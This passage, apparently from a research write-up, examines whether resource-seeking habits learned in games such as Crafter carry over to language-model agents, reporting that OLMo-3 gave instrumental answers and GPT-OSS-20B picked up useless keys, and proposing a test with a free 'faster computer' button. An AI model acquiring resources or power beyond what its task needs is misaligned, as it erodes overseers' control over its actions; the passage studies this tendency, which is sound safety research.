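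We can't learn from the games how often every task will need the same resource, because their designers wrote that need into the recipes. Tarsney adds that the general thesis that agents tend to seek power predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. A coding agent choosing between two computers is nowhere near that position, so its exact goal and the price of the faster machine should affect its choice more than any general tendency to seek power.

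Crafter's rewards also run out, and the coding tasks used to train language models are similar because they usually end when the tests pass. Other work has no natural end. An agent running a business for as much profit as possible, for example, can always make progress by earning more money, so neither Crafter nor a coding test is a good guide to when it would stop.

The starting point matters more, because a language model may have already learned relevant habits from text. OLMo-3 gave instrumental answers to a quarter of the prompts before any reinforcement learning, and GPT-OSS-20B picked up useless keys in mazes it hadn't been trained on. Reinforcement learning may strengthen such habits, weaken them or leave them unchanged, and we can't learn which from an agent trained from scratch.

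For these reasons, numbers from the games shouldn't be used as forecasts. The share of exceptions that agents needed in training differed about tenfold between the keys-and-chests game and the mouse maze, so a company can't use it to work out how many coding tasks should make extra computing time useless. Rates don't carry over well from one language model to another either. In *Instrumental Choices*, the models' rates ranged from zero to 17.3 per cent on identical tasks.

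Researchers could test transfer directly and fairly cheaply by giving a language model the same coding tasks before and after training on TextCraft, with a free button for requesting a faster computer. In half of the tasks, the instructions would say that the faster computer makes no difference. If the model pressed the button more often in those tasks after training than before, something like a gathering habit would have carried over from the game. The researchers could then charge for each request and find the price at which the model stops requesting the faster computer.
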